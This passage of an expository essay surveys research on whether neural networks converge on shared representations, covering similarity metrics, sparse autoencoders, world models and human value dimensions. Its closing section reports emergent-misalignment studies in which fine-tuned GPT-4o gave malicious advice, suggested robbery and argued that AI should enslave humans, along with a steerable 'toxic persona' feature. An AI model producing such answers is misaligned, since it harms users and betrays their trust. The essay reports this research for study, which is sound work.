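With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units, the similarity score expected by chance is already about 0.5. The share of common neighbours expected by chance is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, so it doesn't depend on width. Depth also matters, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing a 30-layer network with a 12-layer one gives 360 chances of a high score by luck.

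To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the highest score each time, and found the level τ that only about 5% of these scores exceeded. They then converted each real score s into (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s was below τ. For example, if τ is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. With more capable language models, the two networks' representations increasingly matched in which inputs were close together, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge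 on local neighbourhoods and not on one overall geometry.

### Coarse and fine agreement

In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car might be any other car, because the collection has nothing better. Koepke and colleagues therefore enlarged the collection to 15 million captioned pictures, and the score for agreement between vision and language models on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, a vision network may match a car with another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement as the collection grew. Agreement between vision and language remained stable when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items.

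Short captions leave out much of what a picture shows, which might explain the disagreement over details. To test this, the researchers had an AI model write captions of up to 500 words for another set of photographs. Longer captions helped at first, but the improvement stopped between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that ranks all pairs of pictures by distance, agreement between vision and language networks reached only 51–58% of the level between vision networks. Newer language models that scored better on reasoning and knowledge tests did not continue the trend towards greater agreement with vision networks.

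Two papers from autumn 2026 dispute how to interpret such results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important contrast is between relations and distances rather than between local and global structure. For each network, they joined all the inputs into a tree with the smallest possible total length, then compared which links appeared in both networks' trees. Agreement about the links generally rose with model capacity, even after the correction for width and depth. When they also required the lengths of the links to match closely, agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

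Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that such a tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language models, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats the local one. But they question the evidence against global convergence too. For one family of language models, correcting the highest score across layers turned a positive correlation between CKA and model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead, the correction did not reverse the trend, so global convergence remains an open question.

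Shi and colleagues also attribute at least part of the collapse in large collections to the ten nearest items being much closer to the original. This seems compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion, since two identical representations would agree at short distances too. The networks share broad categories but agree much less about small differences. Milkweed and lambsquarters differ only slightly by the standards of these collections, so the networks' agreement that a field differs from a car park is little help to the conservation group.

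### World models with different eyes

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning to predict the same environment makes world models more alike. Each model had an encoder, which turned camera images into numbers, and a predictor, which learned to forecast those numbers from recent images and actions. The encoders had already been trained on other images, and the researchers froze them so that only the predictors changed.

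The experiments used seven encoders. Four were versions of DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels. SigLIP was trained to match images with text, and MAE was trained to fill in missing parts of images. These six were transformers, the same general design as most language models. The seventh was a ResNet, an older design that applies the same small detectors across the whole image. The tasks in the five simulated environments were getting through a maze, getting past a wall, pushing an object, manipulating a rope, and manipulating a pile of granular material.

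The predictor with the smallest DINOv2 encoder planned best overall, so it served as the reference for comparing the others. In most environments, the predictors for SigLIP and MAE came to share more neighbours with the reference during the first ten rounds of training. Similarity between the encoders doesn't fully explain this. After one round, the predictors were mostly less alike than their encoders, and many then became more alike without moving closer to their own encoders. For several pairs of good models, stitching also preserved much of the ability to plan. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that a shared prediction task can bring different models closer together.

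The ResNet model's representations remained unlike the other models' in all five environments. It also often planned poorly, succeeding at the pushing task 26% of the time, against 90% for the reference model. But poor performance can't fully explain the difference, because in the maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than the models with the three larger DINOv2 encoders (72–74%). A world model can evidently be as useful for a task as other models without closely resembling them.

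The study doesn't test whether different goals lead to different concepts, because all the predictors had the same design, the same kind of objective and the same environments. Each also had to predict only what its encoder recorded.

### Alike before training

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that trained language models were less alike in their representations than untrained ones. They gave models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained copies with random weights. If networks become similar by learning about the same world, the trained models should have been more alike.

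These scores aren't corrected for layer width, which could explain part of the difference. With 800 problems and a layer of 4,096 units, random noise would be expected to score 0.84. But the untrained models also had more nearest neighbours in common (0.592 against 0.435), and width doesn't inflate that measure. Some of the similarity between language models therefore probably comes from their common design, since even a network with random weights preserves part of the structure of its input.

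Usama and Chang also divided each trained model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The models seem to have encoded the problems similarly and then processed them differently. Pairs of models that gave different answers even had slightly more similar representations (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). Similar representations therefore don't guarantee that models behave similarly or hold similar values.

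The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike, whereas questions about science or common sense allow several good approaches. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

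### The same data with different objectives

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing value-dependent selection by keeping the data fixed and changing only the objective. They compared pairs of networks trained on pictures that each contained a shape and a digit and varied in colour. In some pairs, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In others, one learned shape and digit while the other learned shape and colour. In the last pair, both networks learned all three. Networks whose tasks overlapped more developed more similar representations.

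This is direct evidence that an objective can affect what a network represents even when the data stay the same. However, the pairs with more overlap in their tasks also had more to learn. A network that has to name shape, digit and colour must keep all three, so the number of tasks may account for some of the increase in similarity. In separate experiments, the researchers varied how many training examples two networks shared. Networks that shared more examples were also more similar, and overlap in both data and tasks had the strongest effect.

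*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that if two networks are similar in the information they keep for a detailed task, they must also be similar for any coarser task derived from it. The reverse doesn't hold, because networks that are similar for a coarse task may discard different details. Two models that both forecast wheat yields well could therefore differ in what they record about weeds.

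*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 vision networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs. Some had learned to name the objects, and others were self-supervised, meaning they learned from the pictures without labels. When the researchers combined several similarity measures, the self-supervised networks grouped together even though their designs differed. A self-supervised ResNet was more like a self-supervised transformer than like a ResNet trained on labels. The training objective was not the only influence, because some hybrid designs grouped with networks trained to fill in missing parts of pictures.

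Wu and colleagues also found that the differences between groups were harder to detect with measures that allow any linear transformation of one representation into another. Different objectives may therefore affect how prominently networks store information more than which information they store. The network in the table that gave species more weight is a simple example. A planner that could learn a suitable adapter might be little affected, but one that used the original distances would treat different plants as alike.

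The best-known study of training objectives supports a narrower conclusion than its title might suggest. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) compared 64 vision networks on 23 sets of pictures. They tested whether pairs of networks with relatively similar representations on one set also had relatively similar representations on another, and found that this depended more on the training objective than on design or size. But networks with different objectives had often learned from different data too. For example, only those trained to match images with text had used the largest collections.

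Good performance didn't always require similar representations either. On ImageNet, Ciernik and colleagues found many pairs of accurate networks whose representations had low similarity, perhaps because what varied photographs show can be recognised from several different clues. On narrower sets, such as pictures of flowers, accurate networks tended to have similar representations. There may be fewer good ways to distinguish the cases in a specialised task.

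Networks trained with the same objective and data can still differ. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) reports networks that sorted pictures into ten categories about equally well but arranged those categories differently. Trucks and cars were always neighbours, but some other categories changed places when the researchers retrained the network. These networks had to represent each picture with only two numbers, which is an extreme restriction. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks were more alike. Still, a difference between two networks is evidence of different objectives only if it is larger than the usual difference between repeated runs.

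Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a theory of how objectives could change distances without changing neighbours. They suppose that each input has a few attributes, and that a network represents the input as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute, plus some noise. The attributes are the same for every network, but the weights depend on the objective, the design and the training data. If the noise is small and the directions barely overlap, inputs that share many attributes will be neighbours in every such network, but the exact distances between them will vary.

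The theory assumes that every network gives substantial weight to every attribute of an input. It therefore rules out a network that drops species altogether, as one might if species did not matter to its objective and it had limited capacity. The theory may well describe large networks with broad training, but it can't show that a network trained on a narrow objective preserves the same attributes.

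### Agreement about a human record

Training data raise a similar problem. Li, Vu and colleagues note that many large language models are trained on Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Two such models may have similar representations because they were trained on the same text, or on different text written by people with similar interests.

Sceptics of the Platonic hypothesis argue that adding more kinds of data doesn't remove this influence. People decide what to photograph, which regions satellites image and at what resolution, and which parts of the body to scan. A network trained on all these pictures would still learn about the world through human instruments and choices. On this view, networks are converging on a description of the world at the scale people care about, and there may be other good ways to describe it.

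Defenders can reply that the data record real things. A photographer's interests don't give milkweed its sap or make wheat resemble milkweed, and different datasets should have different quirks that matter less as the data become more varied. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the shared concepts are invented, but a less convincing argument for neutrality, because people's interests also affect how often a distinction appears in the data, and therefore whether a small network keeps it.

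In line with this concern, Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and networks trained to represent text agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. They attribute this to there being less data for rare words, which leaves more noise in the representations. If so, networks should agree most about whatever people mention most. As with colour words, that isn't necessarily what is most common in the world.

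*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that similarity between two networks can't establish what their shared patterns represent. It uses a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern of activity usually occurs when a dog is present, but a horse in poor light also produces it. The pattern could represent dogs, in which case the horse causes an error, or "dog or horse in poor light", in which case there is no error. Finding the same pattern in a second network would leave both possibilities open.

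In one family of theories, what a pattern represents depends on what a system uses it for. A pattern represents dogs if its function is to help an animal respond to dogs. Landau and Keren favour a version in which learning and feedback can establish such functions, so it could apply to artificial networks as well as evolved animals. On that account, two networks could arrange plants identically while one group of plants represents something different in each. Suppose milkweed was the only plant with milky sap in the fields where both networks learned. One uses the group containing milkweed to find food for caterpillars, and the other uses it to avoid sap that clogs a machine. If both then met a new plant with milky sap that caterpillars can't eat, including it in the group would be a mistake for the first network but correct for the second.

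## Are the features found inside networks shared, or products of the method?

Overall similarity scores can't show whether two networks share a particular concept, so researchers have also tried to match concepts one by one, starting with individual neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of the language model GPT-2 that had started training from different random numbers. They recorded every neuron's activity over 100 million tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looked for neurons that consistently responded to the same inputs in different copies. Only 1–5% did. Such neurons seem to matter, though. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse, and that over 80% of them stayed universal at later stages of training.

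The low percentage may understate how many concepts the networks share. Because of superposition, a network can spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for several unrelated concepts. Two networks could therefore share a concept without having a matching neuron for it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the activity of a network that has already finished its own training. Its input is the list of numbers, x, that one layer produces at some point in a text. An encoder turns x into another list, usually a much longer one, in which nearly every number is zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum of directions:

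x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction in the layer's activity, each f is how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the main part of the loss as

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activity. S is a penalty that rises as more f's become active, and λ sets the penalty's weight. In a common variant called TopK, the autoencoder keeps the k largest f's and sets the rest to zero.

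In this method, a feature is one of the m entries together with its direction. Nobody assigns it a meaning in advance, so researchers look at the passages that activate it most strongly and describe what those passages have in common, or ask a language model to do so. They call the set of features a dictionary, and they choose its size, m, and how many features may be active at once.

### One dictionary for several models

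If different models use the same features, one dictionary should be able to describe them all. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tried this by decoding a single set of concepts into the activity of every model in a group. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did the same with four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all four shared the same features. The shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variation in the models' activity, compared with 83.1% for four separate dictionaries. Its features were also 1.8 times as strongly correlated in activity between models as the best-matched features from separate dictionaries.

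Some of this agreement comes from the training. The features used for a passage were often chosen jointly across the four models, and each model's features also had to help rebuild the activity of the other three. Ognev and colleagues accept that this may directly produce some of the alignment they measured. But they never trained the features to have the same meaning in each model. Where a feature had a clear description, that single description worked about as well as descriptions written for the separate dictionaries.

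A better test is to add a model after the autoencoder has been trained. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translated the activity of four models into a common format and trained one autoencoder on the result. For any passage, 32 features were active in each model, and about 24 of them were the same in both models of a pair (the number active in both, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.59 and 0.61). Pairs that included a fifth model, which the autoencoder had not been trained on, overlapped just as much.

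Researchers also use a related tool, the crosscoder, to look for differences between models. It learns one dictionary for two models and classes a feature as exclusive if nearly all of its decoder's strength belongs to one of them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains that the loss favours shared features because a feature that helps to rebuild both models' activity reduces the error twice. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a conventional language model with one that uses only some of its parts for each input, and classed 18,940 features as shared and only 910 as exclusive to the second model. It concluded that the standard method overestimates sharing when the two models' activity differs substantially.

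These results are good evidence that a common vocabulary can describe quite different language models. But all the models had learned to predict human text, so the results can't show whether models with different goals would share one.

### Different features from the same network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same network and data, changing only their random starting weights. They matched the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximize the average similarity, first using the encoders' directions and then the decoders'. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, so 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees.

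Two dictionaries of 32,000 features for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

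The network was the same each time, so these differences can't come from its concepts. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a network's activity, not a list of the features it truly uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the runs) and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). The unstable features responded mostly to punctuation and word fragments. Removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

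The unstable features changed from run to run but stayed within nearly the same subspace, a region with fewer dimensions than the whole layer, so they were not just noise. Different sets of axes can describe the same subspace equally well, as they could for the size and brightness of the leaves. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data that contained 80 features in unrelated directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, but each of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In such a region, the network's information is stable, but each run can divide it into different features.

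They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features recurred, yet automatically written descriptions of them could still score well. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a concept, and recurrence is better evidence.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger dictionary is just a finer version of a smaller one. They inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and checked whether this made the reconstruction of the network's activity more accurate. Some features improved it, so the smaller dictionary must have missed something. For instance, a dictionary of 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", which a dictionary of 768 lacked. Other features made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated features already there.

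Larger dictionaries also combined features. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features, and it split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and German. The decomposition was partial, accounting for 55% of the variation in the directions.

The sparsity penalty helps explain why. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features uses two to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, uses only one. Suppose also that "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1, and that the penalty is λ times the sum of the strengths. The penalty for the pair is then 2λ. A single feature that points diagonally between them reconstructs the same activity with a strength of √2, for a penalty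 of about 1.41λ. The larger dictionary therefore has a lower penalty, although it contains no new information.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest case for objective features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a network builds its activity for each text from at most K features out of M, and that every combination occurs with freely varying strengths. They prove that, under some technical conditions, no other dictionary of features can describe the activity exactly with fewer than K features per text, and that a dictionary with fewer than M features would need at least 2K of them for some texts.

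This is consistent with the example of the blue square, where each property is either fully present or absent. If the blue could vary in strength while the shape stayed the same, no single direction could rebuild every case, and the nine-feature dictionary would lose its advantage.

Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every feature should still find the most common ones. The proof covers any feature that is frequent enough compared with the combined frequency of those that don't fit. They tested this on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and the same threshold of 0.7. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features.

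Splitting also sometimes reversed. A small dictionary had one feature for nearly all words that begin with "a". In medium-sized dictionaries, that feature missed many of these words because narrower features for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered them instead, but in the largest dictionaries a general feature returned. These misses disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many features at once as the largest, so some splitting probably comes from setting that limit too low.

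The 70% and the 30% that Paulo and Belrose report conflict less than they seem to. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, and that the features that recur tend to be those that respond most often. Both results are consistent with dictionaries containing reliable common features and many unreliable rare ones. A rare distinction, such as the one between milkweed and lambsquarters, would probably be among the unreliable features.

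### What each design can find

Peng and colleagues assume that concepts are directions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of autoencoder is built on assumptions of this sort and can miss concepts that don't fit them. In the ReLU design, a feature becomes active when a weighted sum of the network's activity passes a threshold. If a network stored a plant's height as a single number, a ReLU feature could pick out plants above or below some height, but no single feature could pick out only those of medium height.

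Hindupur and colleagues demonstrated the problem with artificial clusters of points that stood for concepts. They scored each feature from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that it was active for all the points in a cluster and no others. The best ReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. TopK instead assumes that every concept needs the same number of dimensions. When the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK described a cluster well only if k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

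Real networks can break both assumptions. For example, language models represent the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions, whereas some other concepts take up only one dimension. Hindupur and colleagues designed an autoencoder that scored 1 on both kinds of cluster, but it assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and they don't claim that it is best for every purpose. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) adds that what we assume concepts are also determines what counts as success. If concepts are directions, an autoencoder has recovered the circle when some group of its directions spans the circle's plane, but if they are points, its features must mark points around the circle itself.

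### The analyst's purpose

Two dictionaries for one network are different descriptions of the same network. Training a different autoencoder on the wheat model doesn't change whether the model treats milkweed and lambsquarters alike. If a dictionary has no milkweed feature, it may be too small, or the photographs used to train it may have included too little milkweed. The conservation group could test the model more directly by training a simple classifier on the model's activity to tell the two plants apart. It could also alter that activity and see whether the forecasts change.

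The data don't determine the resolution, so the analyst still has to choose one. Someone who wants to know why the wheat forecasts fail in weedy fields may need only one feature for everything green that isn't wheat, but the conservation group needs a feature for milkweed. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. Even if Peng and colleagues are right that the features are objective, a dictionary of limited size captures the ones common in the data the analyst supplies.

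This selection depends on values, but it happens in the analyst's description, not in the network. It would matter in practice if engineers wrote a safety rule in terms of a dictionary's features, because the rule could include only distinctions in the dictionary.

### The same picture from different networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks small enough to examine without an autoencoder. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. The chosen pictures then produced mutated offspring. Each picture was generated by a network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. One line of pictures led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout as the skull network, gave it random weights and trained it conventionally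 to return the same colour as the skull network at every pixel.

The two skulls look identical, but the networks produce them differently. Each neuron's activity across all the pixels forms a picture, so the researchers could inspect every step. In the bred network, symmetrical patterns appear early, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight can widen the mouth or make the skull wink. The conventionally trained network builds the skull from an irregular patchwork that becomes symmetrical only in the final layer, and changing its weights produces meaningless distortions.

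The same concepts might be present in the second network along directions that don't line up with its neurons. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by redrawing the activity along other axes and by changing many weights at once in random directions, and the contrast remained. The difference therefore lies in the networks themselves. It shows that two networks, like the two theoretical models of the coin, can give the correct output for every possible input and still produce it in different ways.

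It is less clear what caused the difference. Unlike the conventionally trained network, the bred network grew its structure gradually, had no fixed target and depended on human choices. Visitors may have favoured pictures that changed in appealing ways, and if so, their tastes could partly explain why one weight controls the mouth. The conventionally trained network only had to copy one skull, which did not require it to represent how a mouth might move.

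Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have similar flaws. They cite GPT-3, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and they acknowledge that such failures become subtler or disappear in larger models. But they argue that the internal problem could remain, as it does in the network that produces the perfect skull.

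### Human categories and language models

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models, which learn from human text, also group things as people do. They used data from three classic psychology experiments in which people had judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing. For each of more than 40 models, they sorted the items into as many groups as people had, based on how close together the model's representations of the items were. They then scored how well these groups matched the human ones, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 is the level expected by chance.

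Every model did better than chance, and the average was about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Larger models did not always score higher. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as some models a hundred times larger. But the models agreed much less with people about which members of a category are typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and for most models the correlation with such ratings was below 0.2.

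Shani and colleagues also compared how efficiently people and models summarise the items, with a score that rewards few categories and tight ones:

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its category)

I(X; C) is the mutual information between items and categories. For example, it is 1 bit when eight plants are split into two equal groups and 2 bits when they are split into four. A lower score is better, and the models' groupings scored lower than the human categories every time. Shani and colleagues infer that models favour compression, while people keep less compact categories because these help them reason flexibly.

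The comparison doesn't support that inference very well. The distances come from the model's representations, and k-means, which formed the model's groups, works by making the squares of those distances small. Human categories were therefore bound to look loose by this measure, whatever purposes they serve. A fairer test would also measure both sets of categories using distances based on people's judgements of similarity.

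The agreement about categories is better supported, but it doesn't show that the categories are neutral between goals. Categories like furniture and clothing depend on how people use things, and the models learned from text written by people who use furniture and clothing.

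## Do learned models contain a sense of good and bad?

Some categories depend on what people approve of as well as on how they use things. Predicting when a writer will call an act "cruel" or "cowardly" requires some idea of how people judge such acts. Language models are trained to predict text full of these words, so training encourages them to represent human values. Whether they also hold values is a separate question, and experiments since 2025 have begun to show how training can make a model act on a value it represents.

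### Describing and judging with one word

In the 1980s the philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts like "cruel" thick, meaning that they both describe and judge. A thin concept such as "wrong" expresses a judgement but conveys almost nothing about what happened. Hilary Putnam pointed out that a historian can call a king cruel to condemn him, but also to explain why his subjects rebelled.

In 1981 John McDowell questioned whether we can always split "cruel" into a description, such as "causes suffering", and a separate expression of disapproval. If we can, a model could learn the description and ignore the disapproval. But a dentist can cause severe pain without being cruel, and a parent can be cruel by refusing to speak to a child. On McDowell's view, cruel acts may have nothing in common that a person could recognise without understanding why people condemn them. If so, someone who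 had only memorised a list of cruel acts wouldn't know whether a new act belonged on it.

If he is right, a model that predicts how people apply "cruel" to new cases has to learn a boundary that depends on how they evaluate those cases. Limited capacity also favors learning people's evaluations. One quantity that tracks whether people would condemn an act helps to predict "cruel", "callous", "brutal" and many other words, so it probably takes up less space than a separate list of cases for each word.

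But a system can track an evaluation without sharing it. Simon Blackburn replied to McDowell that the things people find funny may have nothing in common except that people laugh at them. Even so, an observer with no sense of humour might learn to predict the laughter. Williams thought that an anthropologist could learn to use a community's thick concepts by imagining its point of view without adopting it. The alien botanist could likewise learn that people disapprove of cruelty. McDowell's argument is therefore a good reason to expect a language model to represent values, but no reason to expect that it holds them.

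### The leading dimension of word meaning

In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as warm–cold and beautiful–ugly. Ratings on different scales were often correlated; for example, people tended to rate soft things as kind. Osgood's group therefore combined the scales into a few dimensions, and found that three captured much of the variation: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). According to the encyclopedia article *Semantic differential*, evaluation accounted for most of it. Later studies found the same three dimensions in many countries.

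Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for a similar structure in language models. They used embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model first represents each word. To find the kind–cruel axis, they took ten pairs of words that mean roughly "kind" and "cruel" and subtracted one word's numbers from the other's in each pair. They scaled the differences to the same length and averaged them. A word's score on the axis was its cosine similarity with this average. They compared the scores of 301 words on 28 axes with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans.

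In Google's Gemma 3 models, the correlations between scores and ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Three combined dimensions accounted for 40–55% of the variation across the 28 axes, compared with about 11% if the axes had been unrelated. The first dimension was evaluation in both the survey and all three sizes of Gemma. In the models, bad–good contributed more to it than any other axis. The other dimensions matched less closely. The second was strength in the survey but closer to vividness in the models, with axes such as bland–savoury.

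The axes also overlapped. If the angle between two axes is θ, moving a word a distance α along the first also moves it α cos θ along the second. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved "winter" towards "beautiful", for instance, the model became more likely to associate it with "kind". In the smallest model, side effects on the most closely aligned axes averaged about ten percentage points. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern deeper in the network, in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models.

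This is good evidence that language models represent evaluation and connect it with many other properties. It is weaker evidence that evaluation matters most, because the leading dimension depends partly on which scales the researchers include, just as condensation depends partly on the list of questions. Suppose kind–cruel, wise–foolish and beautiful–ugly always agree, and large–small is unrelated to them. Evaluation then explains three quarters of the variation across the four scales. With three scales for size and one for goodness, size would come first.

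The best choice of dimensions is also disputed. In *Essence of meaning*, Shackleton describes research by Peter Dodds and colleagues, who replace the usual three with goodness, power, aggression, danger and structure, and regard power, danger and structure as the minimum. They arrange the first four around a circle. If the four are evenly spaced in that order, a word's goodness is proportional to its power minus its danger. Goodness would then be easy to calculate from the minimal set, even though it isn't one of the dimensions in that set. One reader objected that the study covers only English.

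### From insecure code to general malice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

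*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Insecure code and bad car advice have little in common except that a helpful expert wouldn't give either. The spread from one kind of bad answer to others suggests that training changed something they share. If the model had stored each kind separately, training on one should not have affected the others.

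Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's internal activity and looked for features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. They tested 1,000 of the 2.1 million features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activity while the model runs. The feature with the strongest effect responded most in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other influential features concerned sarcasm.

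These features came from text that people wrote. To predict novels and arguments, a model has to represent what a villain would say next, and that means representing a value. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning then strengthens the villain representation because this makes the harmful training answers more probable, which reduces the loss. The same representation is linked to many other kinds of behaviour, so the model's answers to other kinds of questions change too.

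A simplified calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model in effect gives a weight of 99.9% to a careful assistant and 0.1% to a malicious one, and that the careful assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time and the malicious one 50%. Each insecure answer in the training data multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. After two such answers the odds are 2,500 to 999, so the malicious assistant has about 71% of the weight. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, both assistants write it equally often, so the odds don't change.

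Real training doesn't calculate odds like these. The calculation also leaves out a third character, an assistant who means well but knows nothing about security, and who would be just as likely to write the insecure code. It is less clear why training should favour malice over incompetence, and the answer may depend on which characters were more prominent in the original text.

Two further results support the idea that the model already had the relevant representation. Wang and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning with a grader that gave higher scores to wrong answers. The model still became broadly misaligned, even though a score conveys much less information than a written example. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the activity a question produces in a model before fine-tuning can predict how well aligned the answer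 will be afterwards.

The toxic persona feature also shows that a model's internal representations can change without its behavior becoming misaligned. When 5% of the training answers were harmful, the feature was noticeably more active, but the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when the harmful share reached 25% to 75%, depending on the subject.

### Where the villains come from

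Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice gave misalignment rates of 17–35%. Steering with a single feature that responded to requests for an "evil" assistant raised the rate to 62% in a Gemma 3 model that had received only harmless fine-tuning. Steering with randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

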